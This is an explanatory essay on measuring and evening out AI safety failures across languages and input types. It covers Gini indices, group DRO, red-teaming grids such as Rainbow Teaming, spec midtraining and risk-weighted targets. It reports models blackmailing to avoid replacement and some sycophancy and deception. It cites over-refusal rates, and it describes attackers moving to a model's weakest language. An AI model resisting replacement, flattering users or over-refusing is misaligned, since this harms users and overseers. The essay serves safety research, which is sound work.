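Elshikha's measurements from a cotton field at Parker, Arizona, show the same weakness. Between July and September 2024, the average flow from the drip emitters fell from 0.99 to 0.63 litres per hour, partly because of clogging. Despite this drop, distribution uniformity barely changed, from 42.5% to 43.0%, because flow fell by about the same proportion in the lowest-flow quarter of emitters as in the rest.

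### Reducing the Gini index

Machine learning researchers have started to use these measures on models, mostly to study accuracy. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) calculates the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation of language models' accuracy in simulating people's values across 59 countries. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods by sampling 16 answers to each problem and calculating the Gini coefficient of the success rates. The new method spread its successes more evenly. The paper specifies that a lower Gini coefficient indicates a more even spread when the average is the same. That condition makes sense for safety comparisons too.

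In *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification*, Lin (2026) went further and used the index to correct a model. The experiments covered three classification tasks, where a model gives each label in a fixed list a probability and uses these to pick one. Lin's method adjusts the probabilities without retraining the model. It searches for the adjustments that give the lowest Gini index across classes on labelled examples, then applies them to new examples.

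| Task | Gini before and after | Average accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 0.21 → 0.03 | 75% → 88% | 19% → 85% |
| Drug interactions (5 classes) | 0.67 → 0.14 | 23% → 37% | 0% → 27% |
| Images (100 classes) | 0.18 → 0.07 | 67% → 69% | 0% → 27% |

The weakest classes improved a lot and average accuracy rose, but some strong classes lost accuracy. In the drug task, the best class fell from 87% to 45%. The choice of the Gini seems to matter little. When Lin repeated the news experiment and minimised the average absolute gap between classes instead, every class ended within one percentage point of its accuracy under the Gini method.

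The starting figures also show that the Gini of accuracies can be misleading. Lin describes the news classifier as relatively balanced given its average performance, because the Gini of its accuracies was only 0.21, although it recognised just 19% of technology stories. The Gini of its error rates is 0.62. For the drug classifier, the Gini is 0.67 on accuracies and 0.20 on errors, so it is more uneven than the news classifier by accuracy but less uneven by errors. The normalised Gini is 0.82 for news and 0.87 for drugs, which suggests that both were about as uneven as their averages allowed.

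The method could probably improve a safety classifier that sorts requests into fixed categories, but Lin's results do not show that it would make a chat model safer. A chat model writes free text and has no short list of labels to adjust.

None of these studies measures safety fine-tuning, and evenness indices appear to have no established use for that purpose. The closest study is *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which compares base models with reasoning models. It measures how much their predictions differ at each token and calculates the Gini coefficient of those differences to show whether training changed a few tokens or many. The same calculation on a safety-trained model would measure how shallow its alignment is.

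Applying it across regions would be less useful, because a region that was already safe, like Danish chat in the earlier map, needs little change. To find out whether training reached the right places, a developer should measure the evenness of the remaining failure rates rather than of the changes.

### Inputs without natural categories

All of these indices require a list of regions. When inputs vary continuously, a developer can instead treat each input as a point in space and measure how evenly the test prompts fill that space. Mathematicians who estimate averages from sample points use two such measures, discrepancy and fill distance.

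Suppose that requests mix English and Swahili, and let x be the share of a request that is in Swahili, from 0 to 1. Real requests are spread evenly over this range, but a tester writes four prompts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. All of the test prompts lie between 0 and 0.4, compared with 40% of real requests. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all intervals that start at 0:

D* = largest value of |share of test points in the interval − length of the interval|

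In this example, the discrepancy is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the prompts were at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, it would be only 0.125. In more dimensions, boxes with one corner at the origin replace the intervals, and volume replaces length.

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality connects discrepancy to the error in an average:

|average over test points − true average| ≤ D* × V

V is the total variation of the failure rate, which measures how much it rises and falls across the space. If the failure rate climbs steadily from 0% in pure English to 30% in pure Swahili, V is 0.3 and the true average is 15%. The four prompts bunched near English would give an average of 7.5%, an error of 7.5 points. The inequality limits this error to 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 points. For the evenly spaced prompts, the limit is 3.75 points and the actual error is zero.

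*Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) explains that the estimate plus or minus D* × V always contains the true average, whereas a 95% confidence interval can miss it. But the developer has to know V, which depends on the failure rates in places nobody has tested. *Transport Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that this worst-case bound is often too cautious and hard to compute.

Discrepancy concerns the average, so a test can have a low discrepancy and still miss a small dangerous area. Fill distance is better for finding such areas. It is the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest test point:

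h = largest value, over all inputs x, of [distance from x to the nearest test point]

For the bunched prompts, h is 0.6, the distance from 0.4 to pure Swahili, and for the evenly spaced ones it is 0.125. If the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance, an input's failure rate can exceed that of its nearest test point by at most L × h.

A set of prompts can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a tester adds 96 more prompts at 0.125 to the evenly spaced set, the fill distance stays at 0.125, but the discrepancy rises to 0.845 because nearly all the prompts are now in one place. Every input is still close to a prompt, but a plain average over the set would be badly wrong.

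Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, apply fill distance to training data. They prove an upper limit on a model's largest expected error, and this limit grows in proportion to the training set's fill distance. To keep the distance small, they repeatedly add the available example farthest from those already chosen. Choosing examples this way gave several models considerably smaller maximum errors than other selection methods did. The models predicted numbers, though, so the result is weak evidence about refusals.

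To use either measure on ordinary prompts, a developer has to turn each text into a point. An embedding model does this by giving the text a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, usually placing texts with similar meanings close together. But the failure rate can differ sharply between nearby texts. A harmful request may lie close to a harmless look-alike, though the model should refuse only the harmful one. A harmful English request may also lie close to its Swahili translation, though the tested model refuses only the English version. These sharp changes make L and V so large that the bounds are useless.

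The axes of an embedding usually have no meaning. Rotating the space leaves all distances unchanged but can change the star discrepancy, which is computed over boxes aligned with the axes. Real text also does not fill the space evenly, so a developer would have to compare the share of test prompts in each box with the share of a sample of real requests, instead of with the box's volume.

High dimension adds to these difficulties. Halving the fill distance takes about four times as many points in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. A regular grid of 1,024 points in ten dimensions has only two positions along each axis. Moving one side of a box past a single layer of this grid adds half of the points to the box at once, so the discrepancy is at least 0.25. Theoretical limits for better arrangements are of the order of (ln n)^(d−1)/n for n points in d dimensions. For 1,000 points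 in ten dimensions this is about 36,000, far above the maximum possible discrepancy of 1.

Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. For random points in a 1,000-dimensional cube, the distance between two points typically differs from the average distance by only about 2%, so the nearest test prompt would be hardly nearer than any other. Real embeddings are more structured than random points, so the problem is usually milder. Fill distance can still help testers find unusual requests to examine, but it should not serve as a guarantee about the requests between test points.

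### What to report

A developer should report the level of safety, the worst region, one index of evenness, how it divided the inputs, and the uncertainty of each figure. The table gives this information for the four-region model, assuming 200 test prompts per region.

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, regions weighted equally | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| Worst region: rarely written languages | 30% | 23% to 39% |
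| Standard deviation across regions | 11.7 points | 9 to 14 points |
| Partition | Four regions by language and tool use | |

The interval for the worst region is wider than usual because it accounts for that region being picked as the worst of four. If the developer knows how harmful requests are distributed across the regions in real use, the report should also include an average weighted by that distribution.

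The standard deviation is the best index for most purposes. It has the same value whether it is calculated from failure rates or safe rates, its square can be split into variation within groups and variation between them, and readers can understand it in percentage points. Its main weakness is that it shrinks as failures become rare, even if one region still fails 30 times as often as another. A reader who cares about that ratio can calculate it from the regional rates, which the developer should publish anyway.

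The report should include the partition because redrawing the regions can change these indices as well as the plain average. Splitting the rarely written languages into three, as in the earlier example, lowers the Gini of the failure rates from 0.56 to 0.42 and raises the standard deviation from 11.7 to 13.4 points. Two models are comparable only if the developer divides both models' inputs in the same way, preferably before seeing the results.

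Chance makes every model look less even than it is. In the earlier example of 50 regions with 40 prompts each, the true failure rate was 5% everywhere, so the true Gini was 0, but the expected Gini of the observed rates is about 0.37. A developer who uses the variance can correct for this by subtracting the amount that chance alone would produce. In this example, that amount is about 12, which is all of the expected variance. In the four-region example with 200 prompts per region, it is about 4 of the 136.5.

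A small pilot test can show how many prompts each region needs. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule for deciding how often to repeat questions about brand recommendations, which also works for regions:

prompts per region = 4 × [variance between prompts in a region] / [true variance between regions]

If the average failure rate is 5% and the true rates differ between regions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an evaluation needs about 210 prompts per region (4 × 5 × 95 / 3²) for real differences to account for 80% of the variance between the observed rates.

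## Directing training at weak regions

Once developers know which regions are weak, they can direct more of the training at them. Earlier sections described methods that each addressed one known weakness, such as targeted completion for the later parts of a response, preference training on MiJaBench for attacks on particular groups, and the advice chats and unused tool definitions that Kutasov and colleagues used to improve behaviour with tools. A more general method recalculates during training which region is weakest and concentrates on it.

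### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises

the largest average loss in any region

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version stable enough for large neural networks. Each region has a weight. After each batch, the method multiplies each weight by exp(η × the region's loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. The training step then multiplies each region's gradient by its weight.

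The table shows one update with η = 0.5 and invented losses.

| Region | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 0.1 | 25% | 1.05 | 20.2% |
| Other widely spoken languages | 0.2 | 25% | 1.11 | 21.3% |
| English tool use | 0.4 | 25% | 1.22 | 23.5% |
| Rarely written languages | 1.2 | 25% | 1.82 | 35.0% |

If the losses stayed the same, the rarely written languages would have 97% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, their loss falls as the model learns, and the weight moves to whichever region then has the highest loss.

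Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. In each dataset, most examples fit a misleading pattern. For example, only 56 of the 4,795 bird photographs in the training set showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the group on which the model did worst.

| Training | Birds | Celebrities | Sentences |
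|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

After full training, the models fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and changing the groups' weights had little effect. Group DRO therefore needed strong regularisation, meaning measures such as early stopping that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Fine-tuning a language model for one or two passes over the data has a similar effect, but a developer who repeats a small set of refusals many times could lose the benefit.

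A simpler method gives rare groups a fixed higher weight. This worked nearly as well on the photographs, but on the sentences it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Rare groups are not always difficult, and fixed weights cannot adjust to a group's difficulty.

The weakest group can also change quickly. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the data source on which the model did worst changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, depending on the training method. Their method samples the source with the highest recent loss, after adding a bonus for sources it has not sampled lately. Compared with sampling all sources equally, it raised accuracy on the weakest source by 1.4 to 7.0 points in six main settings, while average accuracy fell slightly in three of them. The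 models had at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the sources was a safety dataset.

A high loss can be a misleading sign of unsafe behaviour. A model that writes a language badly gives every sentence in it a low probability, including a refusal. Group DRO might then direct training at grammar in a language where the model already refuses reliably. Zang and colleagues compared their method with one that reduces this problem by measuring each source's loss against that of a model trained for that source. Setting the weights by failure rates would be more direct, but it requires generating and grading answers during training.

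### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by grouping problems according to how often the model solved them and updating the groups as the model improved. Giving more weight to the difficult groups raised the share of mathematics problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%.

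They also tried giving harder problems more attempts without increasing the average number of attempts per problem. This could help train refusals that a model almost never produces. If it refuses a request 1% of the time, four attempts have a 4% chance of including a refusal to reward, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance.

A developer could group harmful prompts by refusal rate in the same way. But some of the prompts the model refuses least often would probably be harmless ones mislabelled as harmful, and training on these would increase over-refusal. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to safety, giving more weight to individual adversarial examples with a high loss. None of these methods can improve behaviour in a region that has no training examples.

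### Filling a grid with examples

Developers can cover such regions by listing the combinations they care about and generating examples for each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of request. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit a second cell, and a judge compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in that second cell. The cell keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. The search spends more time on cells that do not yet have an effective prompt.

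Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 such grids for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,500 prompts in all. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and tested it on the other three, where the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded. The test prompts came from searches against the original model, so they mostly measured weaknesses that the training had already targeted. The researchers expect further rounds of searching and training to help.

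One prompt per cell is also a small sample. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that relying on a single attacking model restricts the range of prompts found. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a grid of 10 risks and 12 styles to collect 800 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Each prompt needs a good response before it can become a training example, so a full grid of prompts can still leave gaps in the training set. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own refusals to about 40,000 harmful political prompts. After one attempt, 19.9% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these would have removed many of the prompts that were hardest for the model to refuse. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.2%.

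The repair may not carry over to the next model either. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used this kind of search on four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Developers therefore have to repeat the search for each new model.

Newer systems both choose the cells and fill them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts with one example of a failure. An AI agent proposes categories of requests that might cause the same failure and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each. It then chooses how much weight each category gets in training and how much ordinary data to mix in. The system also keeps some categories out of training for testing.

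One targeted failure was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 5.3% of prompts in the categories kept out of training, and on 1.1% it was stubborn with users who were right. On a benchmark from other researchers, however, its sycophancy rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the agent's categories probably missed many forms of sycophancy. The improvement was also much smaller for a Llama model, where 85% of the training data had to be ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities.

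In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents propose training methods as well as data. The best methods significantly reduced the ten types of failure they targeted, including deception and jailbreaks.

### Protection that lasts through later training

Customers often fine-tune a model again after its developer has repaired it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested whether the choice of safety examples affects how well refusals survive this later training. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions and refusals to harmful prompts. Some versions used only the 5,000 refusal examples most similar to a later training dataset, and others used only the 5,000 least similar. The researchers measured similarity by comparing a model's internal activity on both kinds of data. The table gives the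 share of harmful answers after the later training.

| Later training data | Most similar 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | Full set of about 7,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions asking for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 67.0% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 44.7% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Conversation summaries (SAMSum) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

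In three of the four cases, refusals lasted better when the safety examples were unlike the later data. The benchmark has only about 300 prompts, so any one difference of this size could easily be due to chance. However, most of the other comparisons showed the same pattern, and the gap on SAMSum reached 10.3 points for a 13-billion-parameter model.

Gradient similarity is a possible explanation, since refusals learned from similar examples may be the easiest to overwrite. If so, a developer who repairs a weak region using only examples from that region could lose the repair when a customer trains on similar data.

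The paper suggests keeping safety data private and choosing, for each customer, a model whose safety data is unlike the customer's. But the full set gave better protection than either subset in every comparison, so discarding similar examples would be a mistake. Continuing to train on refusals mattered more than choosing them carefully. When safety examples made up 3% of the SAMSum training data, the model trained on the full set gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time, compared with 29.7% when the SAMSum data contained no safety examples. The study did not test multi-turn conversations or tool use.

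### Teaching principles instead of filling cells

No grid can list every situation, so another approach is to teach a model the reasons behind its safety examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this with a model spec, a document similar to Anthropic's constitution. Like Kutasov and colleagues, they midtrained models on synthetic documents, which discussed the spec and explained the reasoning behind it. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats that followed the spec.

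A small experiment shows how the documents affect what a model learns from the chats. Two copies of a Llama model received the same fine-tuning examples, which expressed preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

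The safety experiment used a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. In the tests, as in the blackmail scenario, the model could do harm to avoid being replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved | Qwen3-32B misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn chats, but the improvement carried over to long tasks with tools. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. With enough examples, though, fine-tuning on written reasoning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B.

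Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more of them, which resembles the choice between teaching principles and filling individual gaps in coverage. They expanded a five-rule spec with either the reasons for each rule or many subrules, and both versions reduced misbehaviour. With the original rules, Qwen2.5-32B justified a harmful action by reinterpreting a safety rule in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

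These results are good evidence that principles can carry over from chat to tool use, but weaker evidence that principles can cover harms nobody anticipated, because the spec and the tests were both about self-preservation.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, then training it to reason. The documents improved the model's answers to questions about similar scenarios but had no clear benefit on tests with tools. On most chat tests, documents about AIs behaving badly worked about as well.

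The two findings are compatible. OpenAI used stories about particular situations instead of explanations of a spec, and deliberately left out safety fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that neither their documents nor fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. Principles therefore seem to make safety examples more effective without replacing them.

### Over-refusal as the cost of coverage

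Training a model to refuse requests in one region can make it refuse harmless requests there and elsewhere. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda. The table shows the effect of training on refusals alone.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% |
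| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The third row shows that the model had learned to refuse most things that looked dangerous. The first two rows alone would suggest that safety had spread from politics to every kind of harm.

Training on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, made the model's refusal boundary more precise. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. At those rates, if the model received 2,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones on a subject, it would answer about 574 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones than before. That is probably acceptable if the subject is political leaflets, but far too dangerous if it is biological weapons.

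Other methods reduce over-refusal further. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, an existing safety dataset, raised safe answers from 68.9% to 91.2% but also raised over-refusal from 5.1% to 18.9%. Their method lets the model look up safety rules when needed, and rewards it for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It reached 99.0% safe answers with 4.3% over-refusal.

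Over-refusal fell on only one of the five benchmarks, OR-Bench, and some of the training prompts came from the same collection as that benchmark. On the other four, average over-refusal rose from 2.6% to 4.1%, compared with 10.0% for STAR-1. The same family of judge models scored the answers in both training and testing, which may have favoured the method.

### Equal protection or protection by risk

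Worst-group training assumes that the weakest region deserves the most effort. One argument for this is that it is fair, since Yoruba speakers have the same claim to protection as English speakers and did not choose which languages developers have the most data for. Sagawa and colleagues mention equity as one reason to care about groups where a model does badly.

Training on weak regions also has a practical advantage, because a limit on the worst region's failure rate holds however the mix of requests across regions changes. A model that fails on at most 3% of harmful requests in every region will fail on at most 3% overall. The four-region model from earlier sections also had an average failure rate below 3%, but that rate would approach 30% if most harmful requests came in rarely written languages.

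Equal failure rates do not mean equal protection. A 2% failure rate for insults is much less serious than a 2% rate for instructions to make a nerve agent. Extra refusal training in Yoruba can also make a model as safe as it is in English but less useful, so a fair comparison has to include how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The alternative is to direct training where it prevents the most harm:

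expected harm = harmful requests × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose a model receives a million requests for help with fraud in English and fails to refuse 1% of them, and receives 10,000 in a rarely written language and fails to refuse 30%. If each failure does one unit of harm, the English failures do 10,000 units and the others do 3,000. Halving the English failure rate would prevent 5,000 units, more than eliminating every failure in the other language. If the two repairs took the same effort, a developer who started with the region with the highest failure rate would prevent less harm.

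Measuring exposure helps with this calculation. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of requests that cause violations and are general enough to come up in real use.

But exposure partly reflects past neglect. People use a model less if it works badly in their language, and the low number of requests then becomes a reason not to improve it. Severity is even harder to estimate. If 500 requests about weapons have a 2% failure rate, the 10 failures account for 10,000 units of harm at 1,000 units each, but only 1,000 at 100 units each. An error in the severity estimate could change the developer's priorities more than any safety test.

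Attackers weaken the case for using exposure, because they can move to the weakest region. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of weapons requests in 39 languages and 30% in a 40th. The average failure rate across the languages is 0.85%, but an attacker who finds the weak language needs about three attempts instead of 1,000. More training in the other 39 languages would do almost nothing to stop that attacker.

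This argument also has limits. If the second-weakest language had a failure rate of 25%, completely repairing the weakest would raise the attacker's expected number of attempts only from 3.3 to 4. An answer in a language that the model writes badly may also be less useful to the attacker. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too wide a range of worst cases can produce overly pessimistic models optimised for implausible situations. For a chat model, that could mean refusing many harmless requests. Some harms also involve no determined attacker searching for the weakest language, such as when someone in a crisis asks for advice and gets a bad answer.

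Developers should therefore set a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm according to its severity, rather than the same rate for every harm, and apply it equally to every language and group. The limit might be 0.1% for weapons and 2% for fraud, with a separate limit on over-refusal. Once every region meets its limits, the developer can direct further training to the regions with the highest expected harm. Meeting the limits first protects small groups, which would otherwise get low priority because their total harm is smaller, and keeps attackers from finding an easy route to the worst harms.

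Strict limits on failure rates take many prompts to check. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 random prompts with no failures. Checking 40 languages separately takes about 120,000 prompts. Developers could probably do this much testing only for the few most severe harms.
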